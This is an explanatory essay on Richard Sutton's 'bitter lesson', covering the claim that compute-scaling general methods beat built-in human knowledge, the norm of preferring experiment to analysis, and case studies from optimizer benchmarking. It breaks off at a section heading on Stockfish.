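# The bitter lesson as a claim about AI design and as a rule for researchers

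## What Sutton's essay says about building AI systems

"The bitter lesson" is a thesis about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in a short essay in March 2019. People now use the name for two different claims. The design claim, which is Sutton's own, is that in the long run AI systems built on general methods that use more computation beat systems with human knowledge built in. The research norm is that AI researchers should prefer experiment to analysis when deciding what to believe or do.

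Suppose a team writing a program to play Go must decide whether to hand-code the strategy that strong players know or let the program find its own through play. The bitter lesson's claim about AI design bears directly on that choice. The team may also wonder whether to spend a week reasoning about what a large training run will do before starting it. That is a question about how to conduct research, and it comes up however the program is designed.

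Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It is one of the general methods that he thinks have proved most effective.

### Compute, search, learning and built-in knowledge

"Compute" is shorthand for the amount of computation available to train or run a system. The two main ways to use a great deal of it are search and learning. In search, a program works through possible actions and their consequences before it chooses. A chess program, for example, examines its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, and more compute lets it look further ahead. In learning, a program adjusts its internal numbers based on data or experience, and more compute lets it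 adjust more numbers using more data. Both methods are general because they work across domains and improve with more compute.

Built-in knowledge is the facts, features or rules about a domain that designers put into a system instead of letting it find them. In the 1970s, for example, AI researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and wrote their answers as hundreds of if-then rules, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). The program therefore lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

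Systems with built-in human knowledge had more prestige in those days. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton recalled that researchers called search and learning "weak methods" and reserved the word "strong" for systems that relied on human knowledge. He said he had always been rooting for the weak methods.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton (2019) bases his argument in *The Bitter Lesson* on the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. He argues that most researchers have nevertheless worked as if the compute available to their systems were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve them. But over "a slightly longer time than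 a typical research project", far more compute becomes available, and methods that cannot use it fall behind.

Sutton gives four examples, starting with chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed by the result. They said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy, and it was not how people played chess anyway.

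Computer Go followed the same pattern as chess twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting human knowledge or the special features of the game. Sutton judges that this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once search worked at scale. Learning also mattered more than it had in chess in 1997. Go programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how well the game is likely to turn out from a given position.

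In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states and estimate the probabilities statistically. The second group did much more computation and won. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation, along with huge training sets.

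Early computer vision methods searched images for edges, "generalized cylinders" (tube-like solids from which a program could assemble an object's shape), or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small, distinctive patches). Modern neural networks have replaced these methods and perform much better.

Sutton draws four historical observations from such cases:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
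2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The lesson is bitter, he adds, because the success comes at the expense of an approach that people liked better.

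Much of the argument depends on the third observation. If built-in knowledge only added a fixed improvement, designers could keep it and scale up the general method as well. Sutton concedes that this is possible in principle, since knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why they conflict in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. People become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. And human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to benefit from more compute. The first two reasons are about researchers rather than machines, and a team with enough money and discipline might avoid them.

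Sutton's four examples are limited evidence, because he chose them for their prominence and does not count the general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed. But they are hard to dismiss, because specialists in chess and Go had worked for years on the assumption that methods built on human knowledge would win.

The essay ends with advice on what to build. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and so are the things minds think about, such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He argues that designers who look for simple versions of these to put into a machine will never finish. They should build in only the methods that can find and capture such complexity, so that the system can make its own discoveries rather than merely contain what people have discovered. Some readers take the warning against looking for simple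 versions as advice about how researchers themselves should think.

### The design claim stated exactly

The design claim concerns two AI systems for the same kind of task. One gets its performance mainly from a general method that can use more compute, and the other mainly from knowledge its designers built in. The claim is that if compute keeps getting cheaper, the system with the general method will perform much better over a period somewhat longer than a research project.

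Sutton compares how approaches perform as compute grows. The comparison leaves open which is better with today's compute, and his second observation favors built-in knowledge there. Cheap compute also makes no difference without a method that can use it. In his account of speech recognition, the change came when massive computation was available and someone had found a way to use it well.

How soon a general method overtakes a system with built-in knowledge depends on how much more compute it needs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast interview with Sutton and the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab, Sutton used the rule of thumb that compute doubles every 18 months, which gives a factor of about 100 in ten years. At that rate, if the general method needs *R* times as much compute as a fixed budget buys today, the wait is 1.5 × log₂ *R* years. That is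 about ten years for *R* = 100, thirty for a million, and sixty for a million million. The design claim could be true in all three cases but useful to a working engineer only in the first. The calculation also assumes that the rival system does not improve, as Sutton claims in his third observation. If that system gains from compute too, the wait will be longer and may never end.

### How much knowledge is too much

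Sutton's own vision example shows that the design claim must allow some built-in knowledge. Modern vision networks, he writes, use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances. A convolution is a small filter that a network slides across an image, applying the same numbers at every position. Training sets those numbers, which determine the patterns the filter detects. But by using convolution, the designers build in a fact about images, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

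Convolution also builds in a symmetry, since the filter's response shifts when the image does. A few paragraphs later, Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, so the two passages cannot both be blanket rules. The most natural way to reconcile them is to consider whether the built-in part lets a system keep improving as compute grows. The designer fixes a SIFT feature in advance, so training cannot improve it. Convolution fixes only how a network shares features across positions. The network still learns the features themselves, so more data and compute continue to help.

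Sutton's later remarks fit this reading. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), a student newspaper report on his lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that he contrasted vision models that learned their own image processing with models in which people had programmed skills such as edge detection. He also predicted that future textbooks would say, "Sure, we should build in some good domain knowledge", and then turn to the larger matter of letting a system grow its knowledge in an open-ended way. His stated aim for his own design, however, is a mind that contains nothing specific to the world, with a core that might fit into five pages of code.

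In May 2026, Sutton compressed the essay into 26 words in a post on X. As he paraphrased it on the Sequoia Capital podcast, researchers should not let human knowledge distract them, as it has many times, and should concentrate on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He then corrected a common misreading, saying, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." So Sutton accepts ingenuity as long as it goes into how a system learns or searches. When asked whether he meant methods that scale with computation rather than with data, he instead contrasted computation with human input.

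### Whether language models count

The hardest case is the large language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of human writing to predict the next word or word fragment. The learning procedure is very general and uses vast amounts of compute, yet most of the knowledge in the model came from people.

Patel told Sutton in 2025 that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models clearly use massive computation and will scale with it up to the limits of the internet, but that they also put in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience, from the consequences of their own actions, to perform better and scale further. Language models would then be another approach that relied heavily on human knowledge and was overtaken by something more general. Patel asked why nobody could start from a language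 model and add learning from experience. Sutton said that this need not be bad but in practice always has been. He thought the cause was that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he admitted he was speculating.

By 2026, Sutton saw language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He told interviewers from Sequoia Capital that taking in the whole internet had allowed enormous scaling, but that the internet is finite and relying on it eventually holds the models back. Developers hope to escape that limit with synthetic data, which is training material that programs generate. One of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, asked whether using synthetic data was itself a general method that leverages computation. Sutton said no, and called it "a big mistake". His co-founder, Khurram Javed, said that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good,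 so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Huang answered that a model's falling error could settle that, and that newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and keep correcting them against the real world. He was right that simulation takes human labour, but he did not show that this labour must stop improving the systems, which the design claim would need.

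At MIT Sutton was more open about the outcome. "We just have to see", he said, whether an opposing approach will supersede language models.

Sutton's double verdict on language models could leave the design claim predicting nothing about them. A supporter can count them as a general method that used more compute if they keep outperforming other methods, or as built-in knowledge that stopped improving if something overtakes them. Anyone who wants to test the claim on language models has to classify them before the result is known.

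In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Anna Rogers (2026) shows where the classification goes wrong by asking whose knowledge is at issue. Sutton's 2019 essay is about researchers who build their own understanding of a domain into a system, which leaves a loophole for the human-made material that the system trains on. The speech recognition example supports her point. Sutton counted deep learning on huge training sets as a win for computation, although those sets consist of people talking. Rogers's slides also quote a quip by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Firing linguists removed hand-written rules, but the systems still learned from recordings of people. Under the 2019 wording, then, language models look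 like a success for the design claim. Sutton's recent doubts about them rest on a broader notion of human knowledge that includes training data.

Rogers concludes instead that reliance on human contributions is unavoidable where human knowledge is a large part of what a system is supposed to model. She distinguishes a "soft" reading of the bitter lesson, on which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, from a "hard" reading, on which scale is all you need. Sutton's demand for fancy algorithms rules out the hard reading. Rogers objects that the soft reading relies on the analogy with games. A Go program can generate as many games as its compute allows, it can choose where to explore, and the information it gets is uniform in quality. Text has to be written by people, so developers must take what exists, and its quality depends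 on why the author wrote it. Synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that produces it learned from them too. Rogers's conclusion seems right for facts about what people believe, say and want, but it has less force for mathematics or programming, where a machine can check an answer without human input.

OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* makes a different reply. It accepts Sutton's claim that babies and animals do not learn by imitation, but objects that he overlooks how much computation imitation saves. A system that discards what evolution and culture have worked out has to work it out again. Sutton could answer that this saving is the short-term help his second observation allows for. The strength of that answer depends on *R* in the earlier calculation. If learning without human text needs a hundred times the compute, researchers can wait for it to become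 available, but if it needs something on the scale of evolution, the wait will be very long. Sutton's position is also milder than the objection suggests. On the Sequoia podcast he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects future robots to start as copies of earlier ones instead of from nothing.

Sutton objects to purely imitative models, not to every AI system that uses a language model. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), he describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and says that purely imitative models produce new things without evaluating which are good. He thinks systems with a means of evaluation can make real discoveries, and his examples include the game-playing program AlphaZero, the mathematical system AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming tool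 that runs on a language model. The evaluation can come from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. Sutton and David Silver, his former doctoral student, had already argued for more learning of this kind in an essay covered in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. So developers already do what Patel proposed, which is to train a model on human text first and then have it learn from feedback, and Sutton himself finds some of the results impressive.

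The plateau he expects has not appeared either. In mid-2026 Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling language models would stop working any time soon, even as well-known researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever looked for something beyond scaling.

### Objections to the design claim

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who calls himself a non-expert outsider, reexamines the essay's opening example in a set of rough notes. Deep Blue searched up to about 200 million chess positions per second. It also evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess and some from expert study of games its predecessors had lost. When a rook stood behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, for example, one feature gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open file. Nielsen quotes members of the Deep Blue team as saying that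 this was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. He concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid, a triumph of both search and chess expertise.

The correction is sound, and it weakens the 1997 match as evidence for the fourth observation. It does not undermine the design claim, because AlphaZero later reached superhuman play in chess and Go from the rules and self-play, with no hand-made features. Nielsen accepts this but questions the word "ultimately" in Sutton's statement that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean five years, twenty or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. An engineer who followed the design claim that year would have chosen the right method two decades early. Sutton does offer a timescale, slightly longer than a research project, but his own examples do not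 fit it, since by his account Go took twenty years longer than chess.

Nielsen also considers computing problems outside Sutton's examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring numbers into primes, algorithms that came from human understanding have brought far more progress than Moore's law has. Nielsen expects the objection that these are not AI problems, but he thinks it avoids the difficulty by defining "AI" as the problems on which hand-built methods do badly. Factoring refutes the broader idea that computation beats understanding everywhere, but not Sutton's claim, which is expressly about AI. It also raises the question of what kind of problem the design claim fits.

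The most useful evidence on that question is a comment by the physicist Kyle Cranmer, which Nielsen reproduces. In lattice field theory, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid so that they can compute how quantum fields behave. The equations have symmetries, which are transformations that leave the physics unchanged. Cranmer reports that some of these problems are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build the symmetries into the network. He suggests, with a question mark, that a network without them seems to need "exponentially" more data and compute. Danilo Rezende of the AI laboratory DeepMind agreed and said the same of protein folding, molecular dynamics and computer graphics. He proposed that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

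A defender of Sutton can say that Cranmer describes the present, and that Sutton never denied the short-term benefit of built-in knowledge. But if the exponential guess is right, this reply does not help much, because a factor that grows exponentially with problem size can outrun any realistic fall in the price of computation. Exact symmetries also differ in kind from chess heuristics, such as rules about rooks and pawns, which are approximations that a stronger player will find misleading in some positions. Because an exact symmetry holds in every case, building it into a network sacrifices nothing and gives performance no reason to level off. The same is at least roughly true of convolution. The design claim is therefore strongest against built-in knowledge that is approximate or that fixes what the system could have learned better, and weak against exact constraints that leave the rest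 to learning.

The bitter lesson also depends on the price of computation continuing to fall. Nielsen expects Moore's law to keep slowing over the next few decades, and the bitter lesson to lose force as it does. He still guesses that computation per unit cost may improve by a factor of a million or more in that time, through dedicated hardware and chips that stack components in three dimensions, and he notes that organisations may also pay more for training. When Patel asked Sutton whether the bitter lesson would hold once machines match human researchers, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said the pattern of those seventy years need not continue for the next seventy.

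## The norm that researchers should prefer experiment to analysis

A team that spends a week reasoning about a large training run before starting it breaks some versions of the research norm but not others. The table lists four versions, from weakest to strongest.

| Version | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rule: test a claim before relying on it | Any amount of theory, before or after the test | Relying on a claim that nobody has tested |
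| Effort rule: spend more effort on experiments than on theory | Theory as the smaller share of the work | A research programme that is mostly theory |
| Run-first rule: run the system, then explain what happened | Proofs and explanations of results already in hand | Holding up a run to work out what it will do |
| Zero-weight rule: give no weight to an untested argument | Arguments as a source of ideas to test | Changing, delaying or cancelling a run because of an argument alone |

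The testing rule permits the team's week of reasoning. Under the effort rule, whether the week is acceptable depends on how much time the team then spends running and measuring things. The run-first rule forbids it. The zero-weight rule permits any amount of reasoning, provided that the team's conclusions don't affect whether or how it runs the system.

The testing rule is close to ordinary scientific practice, but it is hard to follow when the claim is about the largest run a team can afford. The team can test the claim on smaller systems, but then it needs an argument that they resemble the large one. The zero-weight rule has a worse problem, because no laboratory can run every possible experiment, and each relies heavily on untested arguments to choose which to run. A laboratory that gave those arguments no weight would often be choosing at random. A sensible defender of the rule probably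 means something milder, such as that researchers should trust an experiment over an untested argument when the two conflict.

### Five kinds of analysis

The word "analysis" covers several kinds of reasoning, which go wrong in different ways. A mathematical proof can contain an error, and even a correct proof may be irrelevant if its assumptions do not fit the system. Both problems arose with Adam, a popular optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recount that the paper introducing Adam included a theorem about convex problems, where every low point is as low as any other. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam still worked very well.

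A causal explanation gives the reason a run came out as it did, and a researcher can check it by altering the supposed cause and running the system again. A forecast is a prediction of what an untried system will do. Running the system shows whether the forecast was right, so forecasters build up a record. In a verbal argument, a researcher reasons from premises to a conclusion in ordinary language, where a word can easily change its meaning between steps. Hazard analysis means working out, before a system runs, how it could cause harm and what would prevent that, and most of its value is gone once the run is over.

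An argument against one kind of analysis doesn't necessarily apply to others. The theorem about Adam told engineers little about neural networks, but that is no reason to ignore a controlled study of why Adam works, or a list of ways in which a run could damage other people's computers. Mathematical rigour is also the wrong standard for some of these analyses. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of researchers' opinions, Preetum Nakkiran points out that the theory of evolution and the germ theory of disease count as understanding although nobody can prove them as theorems.

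### The alchemy exchange

The best-known dispute about the norm predates Sutton's essay by more than a year. In a speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for an older paper and said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, *LeCun vs Rahimi*, 2017). He meant that the field relied on tricks that worked well but nobody understood.

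Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thought this was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists naturally study simple phenomena and take up complex ones only once they matter in practice.

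LeCun also said that putting theory first had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, because training was not guaranteed to converge on a good solution. They favoured methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that neural networks worked in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

LeCun's list of inventions is selective. Maxwell predicted radio waves from his equations some twenty years before Hertz produced any. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another contributor to the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, notes that nobody had GPS in mind when Einstein proposed general relativity, which engineers now use to correct the satellites' clocks. The history of neural networks is better evidence, because a demand for theory did harm there. But the demand was for proof, specifically a guarantee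 of convergence. The episode is a good reason not to make proof a condition of using a method, but it has little to do with causal explanation or hazard analysis. LeCun himself called understanding a good thing that more people should work on.

Rahimi had not asked for proofs either. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said the problem was teaching, because newcomers saw entire models that worked like magic and had no small building blocks to learn from. He granted that alchemical methods were important and fixed immediate problems. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted the week after the talk, he and Ben Recht wrote that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They objected to experiments that amounted to beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked, and wanted controlled experiments like those in physics. The next year, according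 to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether the whole still works, which researchers call an ablation study.

The two men disagreed about how much it matters that a field cannot yet explain methods that work. Neither defended the zero-weight rule, so the exchange was not really a dispute between experiment and theory.

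Whether researchers should prefer experiment to analysis depends on what they want from a method. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) tells students that cryptography was also like alchemy before the work of Claude Shannon, and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Testing alone cannot establish that a cipher is secure, because if ten people fail to break it, an eleventh may still try something they did not think of. Testing can much more easily settle whether a language model predicts text well.

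### A rule against theory before experiments

The effort rule has support even from people who want more theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, but they concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues in 2023 that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014.

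*Two rules for good research taste*, an undated Substack post by agarriga, argues for the norm from personal experience. The writer spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning, which represents a model's uncertainty as probabilities, and then concluded that it would never work. From this, agarriga learned that "theory before validating experiments is like the cart before the horse". The post advises newcomers to avoid lines of research that need a lot of mathematics and offer promise instead of impressive results. It also warns against results that hold only for infinitely large systems, such as some theories of infinitely wide networks.

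The post does not mention Sutton or the bitter lesson. It recommends building on deep learning because deep learning has worked, not because computation is getting cheaper. The closest it comes to Sutton's argument is a remark that some older theories need complicated mathematics only because computation was expensive when people developed them.

Despite the slogan, agarriga is mainly advising researchers on how to spend limited time, so the advice is closest to the effort rule. agarriga also makes an exception for anyone with a good intuition about why a new approach would work, which is an untested argument. The evidence is one person's experience, and others have seen the same field differently. Wilson, for example, told Goldblum and colleagues that using Bayesian neural networks to represent uncertainty had seen enormous practical progress. Still, the advice seems reasonable for a student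 choosing what to learn. Its weak point is the phrase "impressive results", because somebody has to work out whether the results are what they appear to be.

### Speculation presented as explanation

The papers that Lipton and Steinhardt criticized in 2018 often had good results. One example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. The paper that introduced it said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly how much the distribution of those signals changes as training goes on, but did not say how to measure that change. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but by then other authors were repeating it as well known.

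The run-first rule itself makes such explanations more likely, though a supporter could blame the problem on listening to explanations. If researchers explain a result only after they have it, the explanation has made no predictions that could have failed. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. They also ask authors to label speculation as speculation, and admit that they failed to do so in their own papers.

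They also complain that papers fail to find out where an improvement came from. They cite work by Melis and colleagues on a series of advances in language modelling that the original authors had credited to new network designs. The gains came instead from better hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the optimizer's step size. When Melis and colleagues tuned every model equally well, a plain LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. The earlier authors had run plenty of experiments and measured real improvements, but they had not worked out which of their changes was responsible.

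Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that publishing before a full analysis may sometimes be justified. A breakthrough paper on image recognition introduced several techniques together without ablation studies, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the result was so significant, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. This is a fair defence of putting results before analysis when the gain is large and further experiments are expensive, but it doesn't cover the many papers for which, they estimate, a few more days of experiments would have been enough.

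Some research requires analysis before experiment. Kyunghyun Cho gave Goldblum and colleagues the example of distribution shift, where a system meets conditions that differ from those in its training data. Researchers usually build a benchmark and improve their algorithm against it. But they learn something about the new conditions from each round of testing, so the benchmark no longer measures how the algorithm copes with conditions its designers did not foresee. Cho therefore wants researchers to specify the shift and settle on an algorithm before they test anything. In psychology, *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* similarly argues that testing is counterproductive until researchers have a sound chain of reasoning from the theory to the test.

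### A re-test of optimizers

The clearest recent example of misleading experiments comes from attempts to improve on AdamW, a variant of Adam that has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Many papers have reported optimizers that reach the same performance 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and one claimed a threefold speedup. Even a twofold speedup would save a great deal of money, since the first stage of training accounts for most of the cost of a language model, but most developers kept using AdamW.

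Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the comparisons were unfair. They tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text from the standard ratio of about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter to eight times that ratio, and in a few cases sixteen times.

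They tuned the optimizers in three phases:

1. In six settings with small models, they started from roughly the hyperparameters that each optimizer's inventors had used. They varied one at a time, kept any change that lowered the error by more than 0.003, and went on until nothing helped.
2. They found that only some hyperparameters needed different values as the model or the amount of text grew. They tuned just those in six further settings.
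3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose hyperparameters for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted values came within 0.003 of the lowest error.

Each optimizer's speed-up over AdamW was the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final error, divided by the number that optimizer used. No optimizer had a speed-up above 1.4.

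| Optimizer | Speed-up first claimed | Speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2× | Under 1.2× (average for optimizers of its type) |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× (average for optimizers of its type) |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speed-up below 0.5 billion parameters |

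Muon and Soap treat a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas Mars and Cautious AdamW adjust each weight separately, as AdamW does. The matrix methods were consistently better on small models. At 1.2 billion parameters, their remaining advantage no longer produced better benchmark scores. Across ten benchmarks, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

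The testing rule would not have protected anyone from the original claims, since the researchers who made them had tested them. A policy of following impressive results would not have protected anyone either.

### What it takes to read an experiment

Much of the error came from the baseline, the system against which researchers measure an improvement. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to what the re-test found.

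Giving two optimizers the same settings does not make a comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay, a small pull towards zero on every weight, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline and recommends a comparable tuning budget for each competitor. Researchers need to know which settings matter and why in order to follow that advice.

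Even a comparison with a well-tuned baseline can mislead if something else differs from normal training. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual, so the results were misleading about training in general. Stopping a run early can also mislead, because error curves may cross as the learning rate falls towards the end. Rankings can also change with the length of training. Muon led at the standard ratio of text to parameters, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times that ratio. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a separate comparison, also found optimizers that beat AdamW only for some training lengths.

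Small mistakes in measuring a model's error become large mistakes in estimating how much compute a method saves. If error *L* falls with compute *C* as *L* ∝ *C*<sup>−α</sup>, a small relative change in error corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that estimates of α for language models go as low as 0.05, which makes the multiplier 20. A 2% difference in error then looks like a 40% difference in compute, so slightly poor settings can create or hide most of the disputed speed-ups.

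Qiu and colleagues used this point against the re-test itself. Searching for the best settings on very large models takes too much compute, so researchers need a rule for carrying them over from small ones. Qiu and colleagues derived their rule from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, using an approach called µP, which requires each training step to change a layer's outputs by an amount that neither grows nor shrinks as the layer gets wider. For Muon, this makes the learning rate proportional to √(*d*<sub>out</sub>/*d*<sub>in</sub>), where *d*<sub>out</sub> and *d*<sub>in</sub> are the numbers of outputs and inputs of the layer. They also made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third matrix method stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the settings fixed as the models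 grew, the advantage quickly disappeared.

This probably explains some of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. As their models grew, the only Muon setting they adjusted was the learning rate, and they ran the full check at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. If Muon's weight decay was increasingly wrong, that alone would have reduced its speed-up. Qiu and colleagues caution that the two set-ups differ too much to reconcile their results fully.

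Their theory also needed correcting. When they ran Soap at realistic widths, they found that the infinite-width mathematics described it badly, and they fixed the problem by splitting the weight matrices into blocks of fixed size. Their rule for weight decay came from earlier experiments, not from µP. Even agarriga, who distrusts infinite limits, makes an exception for µP and calls it part of the most successful theory in deep learning.

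Three of the re-test's four authors have since worked on the same weakness. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) observe that Muon's gains shrink with scale under the usual constant weight decay. Earlier theory had shown that weight decay drives the weights towards a size that depends only on the training settings, so the researchers fixed the size of the weight matrices and of each update directly. They report a speed-up of 20–30% over baselines with weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

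All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, so the method works at that size. To find out how much compute it saves there, someone would have to train a matching model with well-tuned AdamW.

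## Why neither claim implies the other

Every optimizer in that re-test is the kind of general method Sutton recommends, but researchers studied them in different ways. Wen and colleagues relied mostly on tuning and measurement, while Qiu and colleagues started from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. Someone who accepts the design claim still has to decide how much to rely on mathematical analysis.

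Sorting AI research by both choices gives four combinations, and there are real examples of each.

| | Research led by analysis | Research led by experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Little knowledge built in** | Solomonoff induction and AIXI | Large-scale deep learning |
| **Much knowledge built in** | Logic-based AI | Hand-written chess evaluation |

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a method for predicting any sequence of bits. It predicts each bit by a weighted vote of every program that could have produced the bits so far. A program of length ℓ gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a ten-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a twenty-bit one. Solomonoff proved that if the bits come from a computable source, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35*K*, even over an endless sequence, where *K* is the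 length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this recipe to an agent called AIXI, which uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected total. Nobody can run AIXI, because no procedure can tell in general which programs will ever produce a given output. People have built rough approximations, but what they know about AIXI itself comes from proofs. AIXI's design contains no facts about chess, language or space. It does require choosing a programming language in which to measure program length, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice can stop AIXI from ever exploring.

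In logic-based AI, researchers write down what a machine should know as statements in formal logic, and the machine draws conclusions from them. John McCarthy proposed this in the late 1950s. Twenty years later, Patrick Hayes urged his colleagues to write out the everyday physics that people take for granted, such as how liquids spill, and to put off building programs that would use it. Drew McDermott, who had worked in this tradition, gave up on it in 1987, arguing that too little ordinary reasoning is deductive.

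Deep learning developed in nearly the opposite way, through what Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls "performance-driven iteration". In *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (KDnuggets, 2015), Lipton explained why methods can succeed without mathematical guarantees. Such a guarantee is usually that an algorithm will come close to the best model in some class, but every model in the class may be poor. He compared a spell-checker, which is certain to catch some misspellings, with a human editor, who may fall asleep but can improve a document far more.

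People may combine the two choices inconsistently, so the table alone does not show whether the claims are independent. If the research norm implied the design claim, strict experimenters should at least tend to avoid built-in knowledge. Computer chess is a good place to check whether they do.

### How Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation

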